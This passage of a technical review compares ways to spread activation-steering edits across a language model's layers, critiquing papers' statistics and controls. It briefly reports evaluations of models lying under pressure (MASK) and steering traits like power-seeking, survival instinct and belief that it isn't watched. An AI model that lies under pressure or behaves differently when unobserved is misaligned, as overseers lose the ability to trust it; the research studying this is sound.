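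u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

The proportional term responds to the current gap, the integral term to the sum of the gaps at earlier layers, and the derivative term to the change since the previous layer. The three constants K set their weights. Mean-AcT uses only the proportional term.

This method uses less feedback than its name suggests. The controller computes the vectors in advance from gaps averaged over training prompts, so the model receives the same vectors for every prompt.

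The argument for the extra terms is that proportional control leaves a persistent error, so the concept never quite reaches its intended value, however many layers are edited. Suppose the gap starts at 4, and each layer passes on whatever gap remains and adds 1 to it, perhaps by rebuilding the toxic content from other tokens. If every edit removes half the current gap, the gap goes from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and settles at 2, where each edit removes 1 and the next layer adds it back. Even if every edit removes the whole gap, the next layer still creates a gap of 1.

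The integral term keeps growing as long as a gap remains, so it can cancel a steady disturbance, but it can also overshoot. With K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.25, the gap in the example goes 4, 3, 1.5, 0, −1.1, −1.7. The accumulated sum is still large when the gap reaches zero, so it pushes the states past their target, which in a language model could mean oversteering. The gap returns to zero four layers after it reaches −1.7, then becomes positive. The derivative term weakens the push while the gap is shrinking quickly, which reduces the overshoot.

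The paper's measurements follow this pattern. They track how much of the initial gap remains in its original direction, in a randomly initialized 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional control, the gap levels off above zero. Adding the integral term removes this remainder after a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduces. However, the guarantees describe where the gap eventually settles, and a model with 26 or 32 layers might end while the gap is still oscillating. The integral term also relies on a gap from an early layer pointing in a useful direction at a late one, although directions can rotate with depth.

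In the toxicity test, adding the two terms to in-order Mean-AcT lowered toxicity from 0.68% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 1.21% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B, with overlapping error ranges. Perplexity rose from 14.92 to 15.22 on Gemma and fell from 9.83 to 9.56 on Llama. The extra terms can make the total edit larger, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger edit. In a sweep of the three constants on Gemma, toxicity dropped sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off, which suggests that the integral term helps. But the sweep doesn't include perplexity, so we can't tell from it whether a stronger proportional term would have lowered toxicity as much with the same effect on perplexity.

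### Can vectors at different layers conflict?

*Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) argues that separate vectors at several layers may be redundant or work against each other. Each vector comes from its own layer, and nobody has checked that moving activations along one helps the next.

Their alternative, SVF, trains one small network f on hidden states from ten layers to score how strongly a state expresses the concept. SVF first maps these states into a shared 64-dimensional space, with a separate scale and offset for each layer. The edit adds a multiple of the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the score rises fastest from the current state. The direction therefore depends on the input, and the edits at all layers target the same score.

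These are two separate changes, and the ablations do a good job of telling them apart. One version learns a scoring network at a single layer and steers only there. Another trains independent networks at the same layers as SVF and uses them all at once. Both adapt to the input, but only the full method coordinates its layers. This is their accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Llama-2-7b-Chat, in percent, where the right answer is the one that shows the target trait:

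| | Single layer | Several layers, independent | Several layers, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking | 66.6 | 76.4 | 86.8 |
| Power-seeking | 65.2 | 77.6 | 83.8 |
| Short-sightedness | 83.6 | 88.4 | 96.8 |
| Survival instinct | 78.2 | 74.6 | 82.6 |
| Interest in science | 78.2 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Belief that it isn't being watched | 56.6 | 52.4 | 74.0 |
| Narcissism | 50.2 | 50.2 | 90.2 |

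Independent edits at several layers did better than an edit at a single layer on four traits, worse on two and the same on one, and average accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.6%. For wealth-seeking, accuracy improved by almost ten points, but the share of questions on which steering moved the model towards the target answer fell from 70.8% to 68.8%. Independent edits may therefore sometimes conflict, but they usually help. Results were similar for ordinary CAA vectors, whose average accuracy rose from 61.9% at one layer to 64.3% at several.

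The shared space made a much larger difference, raising the average to 87.2%. Open-ended answers, scored from 1 to 4, followed the same order: 2.36 for one layer, 2.44 for independent edits and 2.86 for the full method. Coordination may explain the gain, but so may the shared network's training data. Li and colleagues trained the shared network on ten layers, 15 to 24, and each independent network on only one. They steered only at layers 15 to 18, so the shared network could also draw on what later layers represent. Training each independent network on the same ten layers would be a stricter control.

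Another ablation suggests that the method is fragile. With a linear score instead of a small network, accuracy on three traits averaged 51.0%, compared with 65.0% for single-layer CAA. A linear score gives a fixed direction at each layer, apart from the effect of normalization, so it should do roughly as well as CAA. The stripped-down versions may not have been tuned as well as the full method.

### Strengths that respond to earlier edits

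Coordination can also come from adjusting strengths. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing methods. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability h(t) that a token's hidden state t comes from undesired text, and the edit becomes

t' = (1 − h(t))t + h(t)T(t)

where T is any steering map. A token with a gate of 0.9 receives 90% of the edit, and one with a gate of 0.05 hardly changes. A fixed depth schedule, by contrast, gives every input the same strength at a given layer.

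The gate also makes later edits depend on earlier ones. If an early edit has moved a state away from the undesired region, the classifiers at later layers should give it a low probability, so the later edits are weaker. In the earlier example, the second map would leave the value of 10 almost unchanged instead of sending it to 13. The gate is closer to real feedback than the control method's precomputed vectors because it depends on the states the model produces for the current prompt. But Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the classifiers on unedited states, and edited states may differ enough to cause classification errors.

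Another version trains the gates together with LinEAS maps. Its loss penalizes changes to the hidden states of neutral text. Without this penalty, nothing in the loss keeps the gates low, so they approach 1 for all states and the method reduces to ordinary LinEAS.

Adding the gate improved the steering methods' trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. Some of this benefit comes from leaving harmless text alone, which would make even a single-layer edit less harmful. To isolate the effect of coordination across layers, one could compute the gates from a separate, unedited pass through the model. The strengths would still vary by input and layer, but they would no longer respond to earlier edits.

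## Dividing a fixed steering budget over depth

A gate sets the strength of each edit while the model runs. A simpler method is to fix the strengths for all layers in advance with a formula. Góral, Winkels and Basart do this in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) to steer models towards honesty, with the strongest edits near the middle of the network and weaker ones towards both ends. They treat this as dividing a fixed steering budget, the total strength summed over layers, and argue that the division matters as well as the total.

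### The Gaussian schedule

To find the directions, Góral and colleagues give a model pairs of prompts, one telling it to act honestly and the other dishonestly. At each layer they record the hidden state at the last token, subtract the dishonest version from the honest one, and apply PCA to the differences to get a direction d_l of length 1. Zou and colleagues used nearly the same method for reading vectors, but they also flipped the sign of every other difference. Góral and colleagues don't mention this step. If they skipped it, their directions may be worse, but this would affect single-layer and multi-layer edits alike.

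The edit adds α_l·d_l at every layer l, with

α_l = exp(−(l − μ)²/(2σ²))

Here μ is the layer with the strongest edit and σ sets the width of the curve. In a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, μ = 16 and σ = 4 would give these strengths:

| Layers | 16 | 14 and 18 | 12 and 20 | 8 and 24 | 4 and 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The strengths add up to about 10 across all layers. In general, the total is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ, as long as the curve fits inside the model. The peak is always 1, so a larger σ makes the edit both wider and stronger in total. Góral and colleagues define μ as the middle layer but later describe tuning both μ and σ on a quarter of the test data. They don't report the values they chose.

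The formula also does not account for the growth of hidden-state norms with depth. If the norm grows by a factor g per layer, the strength relative to the norm follows a bell curve of the same width, centered σ² ln g layers earlier. At the 4.5% growth per layer in GPT2-XL, the peak moves 0.7 layers earlier for σ = 4 and 2.8 layers earlier for σ = 8.

### How MASK separates honesty from knowledge

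*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie, because a model that repeats a misconception may not know better. One of the benchmark's propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to deny such a fact, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone. The benchmark also uses neutral prompts to ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it adds two questions to check that the belief is consistent.

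Another language model translates each answer into a value for the proposition. The tested model is honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief, and it lies if the two differ. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief form a third group. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the belief with the truth, so a model that wrongly believes the rate was 3%, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The automated labels agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases.

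Ren and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave honest answers in 18.8% of examples and lied in 23.5%, which leaves more than half in the third group. Their main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, or 76.5% for this model. Góral and colleagues report 20.8 for the same model without steering, so they appear to count only honest answers. Their other unsteered scores also fit this reading.

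A higher share of honest answers can come from fewer lies, fewer evasions or more consistent beliefs, and Góral and colleagues don't report the share of lies. Incoherent text shouldn't raise the score, because it makes no clear claim that could match a belief, but it would count as honest under the other score.

### Results on seven models

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
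| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

The Gaussian schedule scored higher than the unsteered baseline on all seven models and beat the single-layer edit on six. The exception was Mistral, where the single-layer edit had the highest score in the table. The Gaussian schedule also beat LoRRA adapters on the two models for which Góral and colleagues trained them.

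Góral and colleagues give no error bars. MASK has about 1,000 public examples, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for each score, so the Gaussian's 1.8-point lead on the smallest Llama could easily be chance. Its leads on the Qwen models are much larger. The researchers also tuned on a quarter of MASK and then tested on all of it, which probably makes both kinds of steering look a little better than they are.

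The main results include no measure of fluency or general ability. The honesty score partly guards against incoherent answers, but a model could answer these questions more honestly and still write worse text elsewhere. The results therefore don't show whether the Gaussian schedule's extra honesty comes with a greater loss of fluency or general ability.

### Did the single-layer edit have the same budget?

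The formula in Góral and colleagues' paper suggests that their comparison with single-layer steering does not control for total steering energy, although they describe it that way. The best single-layer edit they found for Llama 3.1 8B had a strength of 2, at layer 10. The Gaussian strengths add up to 2 only if σ is about 0.8, which gives the peak layer 1, its neighbors 0.46 each and the other layers almost nothing. With σ = 4, the Gaussian total is five times the single-layer strength.

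If "energy" means a sum of squares, as it often does, the gap is smaller. The squared strengths of the Gaussian add up to about 1.77σ, which equals the single edit's 2² = 4 when σ is about 2.3. With σ = 4, the square root of the Gaussian's total is about 2.7, a third more than the single edit's 2. So the budgets match only for particular values of σ, and the search selected σ by honesty score.

The single-layer edit might also have done better on Llama at a higher strength. Góral and colleagues show results for strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, and 2 worked best. On the two larger Qwen models, the tuned single-layer edit scored lower than no edit at all. Either every setting they tried was harmful, or they had too few validation examples to identify a good one. Their conclusion that single-layer edits can backfire is fair, but these results don't show that spreading the same budget across layers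 prevents it.

### Random, uniform and box-shaped allocations

A second experiment tests the division of the budget more directly. On two models, Góral and colleagues keep the total fixed and divide it randomly over the layers, equally over all layers, or equally over a band of layers around the best single layer (the box).

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.8 | 27.0 |
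| Box | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Random | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Uniform | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| Gaussian | 38.0 | 33.9 |

The differences on Llama are far too large to be due to chance. On Qwen, the uniform allocation came within 2.7 points of the Gaussian, so the shape of the allocation may hardly matter for that model.

The box result is surprising, since on Llama the box is centered on layer 10, where a single edit had raised honesty to 33.3. A likely explanation is that the box was too strong. Góral and colleagues don't give its width or define the norm that makes two budgets equal, and both matter a great deal. For a Gaussian with σ = 4 in a 32-layer model, the matching strengths would be:

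| Allocation | Per layer, same sum | Per layer, same sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 at the peak | 1 at the peak |
| Uniform over 32 layers | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Box of 5 layers | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Single layer | 10.0 | 2.7 |

With equal sums, this box would repeat the best single-layer edit at five layers in a row. Matching the sums of squares instead would make the box much weaker and the uniform edit 50% stronger, which could change the ranking.

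The comparison also gives every allocation the budget that suited the Gaussian, although each shape may have its own best total. If the Gaussian peaks anywhere other than layer 10, the box has a different center, so the comparison mixes the effects of shape and location. A better test would center both at the same layer and try several totals for each.

Two papers give independent reasons to favor the middle layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, *Selective Steering* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along a chosen direction in the early layers, separate clearly in the middle and move closer again near the end. It attributes the incoherent text produced by uniform steering to edits at layers where the prompts don't separate. Yet the uniform allocation did fairly well on honesty in the same model, so the damage from uniform steering probably depends on the strength of the edit and the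 concept. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also suggests stronger edits in the middle, because the examples that shaped its steering vectors had most of their influence there, but it doesn't test this.

The best spread may also differ between models. *First-Order Steering* derives its vectors from trained adapters, which determine how long each layer's vector is. It summarizes the result as an effective layer count,

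P = 1/Σ p_l²

where p_l is layer l's share of the total squared length. Equal vectors at K layers give P = K, and a Gaussian with σ = 4 gives about 10. The averages were 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Steering all layers helped Qwen a lot and Gemma a little but hurt Mistral, so the count doesn't predict the benefit in any simple way. Most of Mistral's loss came from one of the three target behaviors, the use of analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. The all-layer version also used different adapters from the single-layer version, so the layers weren't the only thing that changed.

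### Depth weights from attention residuals

Another way to set the strengths borrows from the transformer design in *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), which replaces the residual stream's plain sum of earlier outputs with a weighted sum. Each layer has a learned vector that scores the earlier outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. This is meant to stop the hidden state from growing with depth and diluting each layer's contribution.

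In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to a steering vector in two small Qwen models that don't have this design. The vector is the hidden state, at a middle layer, of a description such as "speak concisely, directly, without padding", scaled to length 1. A single-point edit adds the vector at that layer with strength s. The distributed edit adds it at each layer i from there onward with strength w_i·s, where the weights w_i add up to 1. Both edits therefore have the same total strength, but the distributed edit has a smaller sum of squared strengths.

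Zhao used 35 Chinese prompts with three random seeds each. Compared with the single-point edit, the distributed edit shortened answers by another 18.6 characters (p = 0.003). It also raised the cosine similarity between the final hidden state and the target words by 0.0017 and moved those words up about 120 places on average in the model's ranking of possible next tokens (p < 0.0001 for both).

These effects are about what a slightly stronger single-point edit would produce. Zhao tested several strengths at the middle layer:

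| Single-point strength | Length (characters) | Final cosine | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 | 0.119 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 185 | 0.122 | 574 |
| 1.0 | 145 | 0.124 | 390 |
| 1.5 | 42 | 0.124 | 274 |

If the comparison used a strength of 0.7, as the main injection experiment did, spreading the edit across layers gains as much as raising the strength of a single edit to between 0.8 and 1.0. Shorter answers are also an ambiguous sign of success, because the vector is meant to make the model concise but oversteering shortens answers too. Beyond a strength of about 1, answers become fragmentary or empty.

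The placement of the edits could also explain the gains. After a single edit at layer 12, the change in the hidden state had a cosine of 0.62 with the vector at that layer, but only 0.18 at layer 23. The distributed edit adds part of the vector at later layers, so that part has fewer layers in which to rotate before Zhao measures the final hidden state. A single edit at a later layer would be a useful control, and so would an edit with equal weights over the same layers as the distributed edit.

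Zhao's controls test whether the vector has a specific effect. Reversing it made answers longer than normal, and random directions lowered the middle-layer similarity to the target words. Vectors for other personas reached 94–99% of the matching vector's raw scores, but a random vector reached 93% of its raw score for style. Measured as an improvement over the random vector, the "honest" persona's vector had only about 64% of the matching vector's effect on style, and the "skeptical" persona's had 38%. The vector is therefore more specific than Zhao concludes. However, these controls don't test whether the depth weights are well chosen.

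Zhao's main comparison of behavior used untrained weights, so it provides little evidence about learned depth weighting. Training the weights for 200 steps raised the final hidden state's alignment with the vector from 0.027 to 0.283 on new prompts. That alignment was the training objective, and a simple way to raise it is to shift the edit towards the last layers.

Zhao acknowledges this limit and also notes that the study used only two small models, which differ in both size and generation, a single AI judge and no standard benchmarks. Zhao also withdrew two findings because they relied on keyword rules whose results barely matched the judge's. On the second model, the vector again moved the target words up the ranking, but its effect on answer length wasn't significant (p = 0.22).

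### Three ways to match strength

Equal coefficients, equal norms and equal final effects are different standards of fairness, and an edit can meet one while failing the others.

Equal coefficients are easy to set, but they don't ensure equal steering at each layer if the steering vectors differ in length or the hidden states grow with depth. Xenos and colleagues also point out that some methods have no comparable coefficient. For example, a transport map applied at half strength and a rotation by 30 degrees don't share a unit.

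Equal norms control how far the edits push the hidden states, but someone has to choose how to add up the pushes. If every direction has length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the length of the combined push is

√(c(Σα_l)² + (1 − c)Σα_l²)

The size of the combined push is the sum of the strengths if the directions are parallel (c = 1), and the square root of the sum of their squares if they are perpendicular (c = 0). *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) uses both a strength of 1 at each of K layers and a strength of 1/√K, which keeps the sum of squares fixed. But its vectors for Llama 3 8B had an average cosine of 0.65, so at five layers the 1/√K rule would give a combined push of 1.9, almost twice that of a single edit. A strength of 1 at each layer would give 4.2, and almost all of the severe oversteering in the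 paper came from that setting. The formula ignores how later layers amplify, shrink or rotate each push, so it measures only the size of what is added to the model.

Comparing edits that have equal final effects takes this processing into account. If each of the ten layers in the first section's toy model shrinks changes by a fifth, adding one unit before the last layer changes the concept's final value by 0.8. A uniform edit needs a total of 2.24 units to match that. If each layer instead amplifies changes by a tenth, the uniform edit needs a total of only 0.63 units to match one unit added before the last layer. With the same budget, either edit can therefore have the larger final effect, depending on the model's gain.

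A budget set on the final effect can fix either the benefit or the damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) limits the damage. For each coefficient, it estimates the change in accuracy on three ability tests and takes the lower bound of each 95% confidence interval. It then picks the coefficient with the largest behavioral effect among those that keep all three lower bounds above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points. The study steers at a layer chosen beforehand, but the same rule would work for depth schedules. In Góral and colleagues' experiment, it would let the single edit, the box, the uniform edit and the Gaussian each use its best strength within the same limit on lost ability.

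Comparing a single-layer edit with a distributed one at the same final concept value is the right way to choose a method, but it can't show whether spreading an edit helps it survive later layers. Adjusting the strengths to match the final values compensates for any difference in survival, which would then show up only in how much strength each edit needed. To test survival, researchers need to apply both edits at the same total strength and measure the concept at each later layer.

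## Choosing a few layers for each input

A fixed schedule such as the Gaussian one can't adapt to the prompt, but the layer where steering works best varies a lot between prompts. *Where to Steer* measured this with steerability, the slope of a line relating the steering coefficient to the gap in log-probability between the desired and undesired answers. Picking the best layer for each prompt after the fact raised steerability over the best fixed layer by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

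A small network that predicted the layer from the prompt achieved only part of this gain. It raised average steerability by 19% on the Llama model and 12% on the Qwen model when used with ordinary difference-of-averages vectors. Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this kind of predictor from one layer to several.

### LayerNavigator: the same layers for every prompt

Trying every combination of layers quickly becomes impractical, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 sets of three layers and 201,376 sets of five. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, avoid the search by scoring each layer without steering the model at all. They reuse the hidden states recorded to make the steering vectors, so the scores cost almost nothing extra. The score of layer l is

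S_l = D_l + C_l

D is discriminability, which Nguyen and colleagues write out as

D = vᵀS_b v / vᵀ(S_b + S_w)v

Here v is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, S_b measures the scatter between the classes, and S_w measures the scatter within them. D is the share of the spread along v that comes from the difference between the classes. If the class averages lie at +1 and −1 along v and each class has a variance of 1, D is 0.5. C is consistency, the average cosine between v and the difference for each pair of examples. LayerNavigator steers the same K highest-scoring layers for every prompt.

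Neither term measures what steering does to the output, and the scores are only a modest guide. Nguyen and colleagues tested LayerNavigator on five models, using one to three layers. It beat randomly chosen layers in 13 of 15 comparisons, and its average lead over all 15 was 1.4 percentage points. It can also choose far worse layers than another scoring rule. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, it chose layers 21–23, and the model gave the desired answer a probability of 51.6%. The other rule chose layers 33–35 and reached 84.9%.

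The choice of layers is also sensitive to wording. When Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, swapped in synonyms and misspellings that kept the meaning of the examples, LayerNavigator's top layer moved by up to 17 positions. Ordinary rephrasing may have less effect, since 17 is the worst case and the changes came from attack methods designed to fool language models.

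### Ranking, predicting and stopping

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. They steered both towards six traits: conscientiousness, Christian belief, claiming to be conscious, wanting allies, wanting influence on the world, and wanting greater intelligence. Each prompt is a yes/no question about a statement, and the target answer is the one that fits the trait. For conscientiousness, the target is Yes for "It is important to be organized and tidy" and No for "I am flighty and irresponsible".

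For each trait and model, the experiments used 700 questions to make one steering vector per layer, 200 to train the predictor and 100 for testing. They steered up to five of the 32 layers and measured the lift, which is the rise in the target answer's probability when the model chooses between Yes and No.

The ceiling is an exhaustive search that tries all 4,960 sets of three layers on each test prompt and keeps the best one. A method that needs much less computation steers each of the 32 layers alone and picks the three with the largest lifts. Depending on the trait, this method reached 93–100% of the ceiling's lift on Llama-3 and 68–98% on Aya. But both methods require the target answer, so nobody could use them on a new prompt.

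The predictor imitates the ranking from the prompt alone. A separate embedding model turns the prompt into 1,024 numbers, PCA reduces these to 25, and a small network turns the 25 into a score for each layer. In training, a softmax converts the 32 measured lifts into weights q_l and the network's scores into weights p_l, and the network minimizes

Σ_l q_l log(q_l/p_l)

which is zero when the two sets of weights agree. The predictor never sees the hidden states of the model it helps to steer.

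A gate then settles how many layers to use. A classifier first guesses from the same 25 numbers whether the target answer is Yes or No. The gate adds layers in the predicted order, runs the steered model after each addition, and stops when one of these happens:

- The new layer raises the probability of the guessed answer by less than 0.1 percentage points.
- Yes and No together have less than 30% of the model's total probability.
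- Their combined share drops by more than 30 percentage points in one step.

If the lifts for one, two and three layers are 20, 31 and 30 points, the gate stops after trying three layers and uses two. It allows at most five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the guessed answer a probability below 50%. On average, it used 2.6 layers on Llama-3 and 1.8 on Aya.

### What choosing per prompt gained

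The main results leave out prompts where the unsteered model already gave the target answer a probability of at least 99%, because steering can hardly improve those. This removes 42% of the test prompts for Llama-3 and 80% for Aya. The table gives the average lift over the six traits, in percentage points, when three layers are steered with a coefficient of 1 at each.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama-3 | Aya |
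|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| One fixed set, picked using the test answers | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Predictor | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Largest individual effects on each prompt | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Exhaustive search on each prompt | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Averaged over traits, the predictor recovered 93% of the ceiling on Llama-3 and 65% on Aya. The fixed set of layers recovered 73% and 63%, so choosing layers for each prompt made a clear difference only on Llama-3. The fixed set had an unfair advantage because it was picked using the test answers. A fixed set chosen on the predictor's 200 training questions would be a fairer comparison.

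Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that on most trait-model pairs no fixed set of layers recovers the benefit of choosing layers for each prompt. The exhaustive search reliably beat their fixed set in 21 of 24 combinations of trait, model and coefficient rule. But they tested only one strong fixed set per pair, the three layers with the highest average individual effects, and steering three strong layers together can be too strong. On Llama-3, steering the single best fixed layer raised the average probability of the target answer for the consciousness trait from 81.7% to 89.2%, while steering the best three lowered it to 73.6%. A fixed set of one strong layer and two inert ones would have worked better.

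The exhaustive search could avoid this problem by picking weaker layers when a prompt needed less steering. When Nelwan and Wicaksono reduced the strength at each layer to 1/√3, the search's lead over the fixed set on Llama-3 shrank from 35% to 18%. So about half of the apparent benefit of choosing layers per prompt probably came from better control of the steering strength.

### Yes and No need different layers

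A search over thousands of combinations will always find one that works well on a given prompt, so the exhaustive search could be exploiting quirks of that prompt. To check, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each prompt with the layers found for a different prompt with the same target answer. The average lift fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points on Llama-3 and from 21.7 to 14.9 on Aya. The layers found for the prompt itself did better for all 12 trait-model pairs, so the best choice depends on more than the target answer.

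But the borrowed layers did nearly as well as the predictor, which led by 1.3 points on Llama-3 and 0.2 on Aya. Borrowing layers from a prompt with the opposite target answer worked much worse. For the influence trait on Llama-3, it cut the lift from 30.0 to 13.0. Much of what the predictor learned may therefore be which layers suit Yes and which suit No. Two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer, might do almost as well.

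Over all 2,400 test cases, steering five fixed layers turned 228 wrong answers right and 249 right answers wrong. On Llama-3, the fixed set improved results by roughly 10 to 19 points on prompts whose target answer was Yes, but hurt results on prompts whose target was No. This is probably because the steering vectors push towards the words Yes or No as well as towards the trait.

The yes/no format also makes gating unusually easy. The gate's classifier guessed the target answer correctly in 96.6% of cases, so on these questions one could output the guess and skip the steering. An open-ended request has no single target word that a gate could check after each added layer.

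### Why extra layers add little

Across all Llama-3 test prompts, the predictor's first layer raised the average probability of the target answer from 77.6% to 87.0%. The second brought it to 91.8% and the third to 94.2%. Some slowdown in these gains is inevitable because a probability can't go above 100%.

Another reason is that the layers' steering vectors are similar. Between layers 13 and 19, the average cosine between two layers' vectors was 0.65 on Llama-3 and 0.61 on Aya, and the most similar neighbors had cosines of 0.92 and 0.85. Nelwan and Wicaksono call the vectors nearly collinear, which is fair for the most similar neighbors but not for the average pair, since a cosine of 0.65 is an angle of about 50 degrees. Still, unrelated vectors in a space this large would be almost at right angles, so the layers' vectors share much of their direction, and steering at a second layer partly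 repeats the steering at the first. On Llama-3, the more similar two vectors were, the smaller the gain from combining their layers (rank correlations of −0.51 and −0.55 under the two coefficient rules). Aya showed no clear pattern.

They also report that the interaction between two layers was only a few thousandths of a probability unit, about a hundredth of a typical single-layer effect, and take this as a sign that the effects don't stack. But if interaction has its usual meaning (the joint effect minus the two separate effects), a value near zero means that the effects roughly add up. The small interaction also explains why ranking layers by their individual effects works so well, because without interactions the best set of three is the three layers with the largest individual effects.

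The clearest evidence that extra layers are often unnecessary comes from the exhaustive search, which had to return exactly three layers. In 33% of its choices on Llama-3 and 61% on Aya, it included one of the model's first three layers, where steering does almost nothing. In these cases the third layer added only 0.02 points on Llama-3 and 0.15 on Aya, compared with 8.0 and 7.3 points when it came from the middle of the model. A third layer therefore adds almost nothing for many prompts but helps substantially for others, which is a good argument for a gate.

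### Too many layers or too much steering?

To measure fluency, Nelwan and Wicaksono had the steered models explain their answers in 200 tokens and measured the text's perplexity with GPT-2-medium. They counted a severe event whenever steering raised perplexity by more than 100. Of 942 severe events, 915 came from one trait-model pair, Llama-3 steered towards wanting allies. Of these, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five, all with a coefficient of 1 at each layer. This pair has only 100 test prompts, so the counts include several layer choices per prompt and aren't failure rates.

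To separate the number of layers from the total dose, Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated the tests with each vector scaled by 1/√K. These are the average increases in perplexity for the pair with most of the severe events:

| Layers | Fixed set, coefficient 1 | Fixed set, 1/√K | Ranked per prompt, coefficient 1 | Ranked per prompt, 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
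| 3 | 160 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| 4 | 810 | 7 | 203 | 4 |
| 5 | 810 | 9 | 374 | 5 |

Scaling the vectors prevented almost all of the damage, even with five layers. The total dose therefore caused the collapse, and adding layers mattered mainly because it increased the dose. The sudden jump at three layers would fit a barrier between error-correcting basins, but the experiment didn't include a test for one. Scaling also weakens the intended effect. On Llama-3, it reduced the exhaustive search's average lift from 32.5 to 23.6 points.

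The appendix reports the extreme case, steering all 32 layers. On Llama-3, a coefficient of 1 at each layer lowered the target answer's probability by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait. For several traits the text also became incoherent, in one example turning into endless exclamation marks. A coefficient of 1/√32 at each layer instead raised the probability by 8 to 12 points. On Aya, steering every layer changed almost nothing with either coefficient.

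The scaled version is a useful baseline because it involves no choice of layers. On Llama-3 it gained an average of 9.2 points over all test prompts and raised perplexity by 5.2. The predictor with its gate gained 16.1 points and raised perplexity by 5.6. Choosing layers therefore added about seven points with little further loss of fluency.

On Llama-3, the gate reduced the average rise in perplexity from 9.4, when always using the predictor's top three layers, to 5.6. All of that improvement came from the allies trait, where the rise fell from 45.4 to 20.1 but the lift also fell, from 15.9 to 10.6 points. For the other five traits, perplexity rose slightly more with the gate (2.7 on average) than without it (2.2).

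This is understandable, because the gate doesn't measure fluency. The rule about small gains ended the process for 86% of prompts, and the two rules about the Yes/No share ended it for under 2%. In a simulation on the recorded data, the gate left three severe events, compared with five for a fixed three layers. A rule that checked the perplexity of the generated explanation left none and had a slightly higher lift, but it would require generating a separate explanation for each number of layers considered.

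### How well the results hold up elsewhere

Nguyen and colleagues have since retested the predictor and found a much smaller advantage. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both papers report an average of 77.6% without steering and 84.2% with LayerNavigator across one, two and three layers. The predictor averaged 91.0% in the original paper and 85.8% in the retest, so its lead over LayerNavigator fell from 6.8 points to 1.6. Since the other figures agree closely, the two papers probably implemented or trained the predictor differently.

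Across all five models in the retest, the predictor averaged 81.3% and LayerNavigator 78.8%. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the predictor with their own fixed choice of layers, which favors layers where the differences between paired examples vary widely. The fixed choice averaged 78.9%, but it had slightly lower perplexity (13.8 against 14.5) and took about half as long to run. A variant that ignores the lengths of those differences averaged 81.5%, slightly above the predictor. Most of its advantage came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B, but the result shows that a good fixed choice can sometimes match a choice made for each prompt.

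The original experiment is also narrow. It used two 8B models and yes/no questions, and removing the near-certain prompts left only eight for one trait on Aya. Each trait and model needed its own predictor, and Nelwan and Wicaksono didn't test whether one would work on a new trait. *Where to Steer* provides some broader evidence for choosing a single layer per prompt. Its predictor also improved steering on the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, and with the two smaller models it raised steerability in seven of eight comparisons on open-ended questions about truthfulness and safety.

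In 155 of the 206 test cases where the unsteered model strongly favored the wrong answer, no method changed the answer, not even the exhaustive search over layers. A larger coefficient might have worked, but Nelwan and Wicaksono used only the two coefficient rules. Their results therefore also don't show whether steering three layers works better than steering one layer harder.

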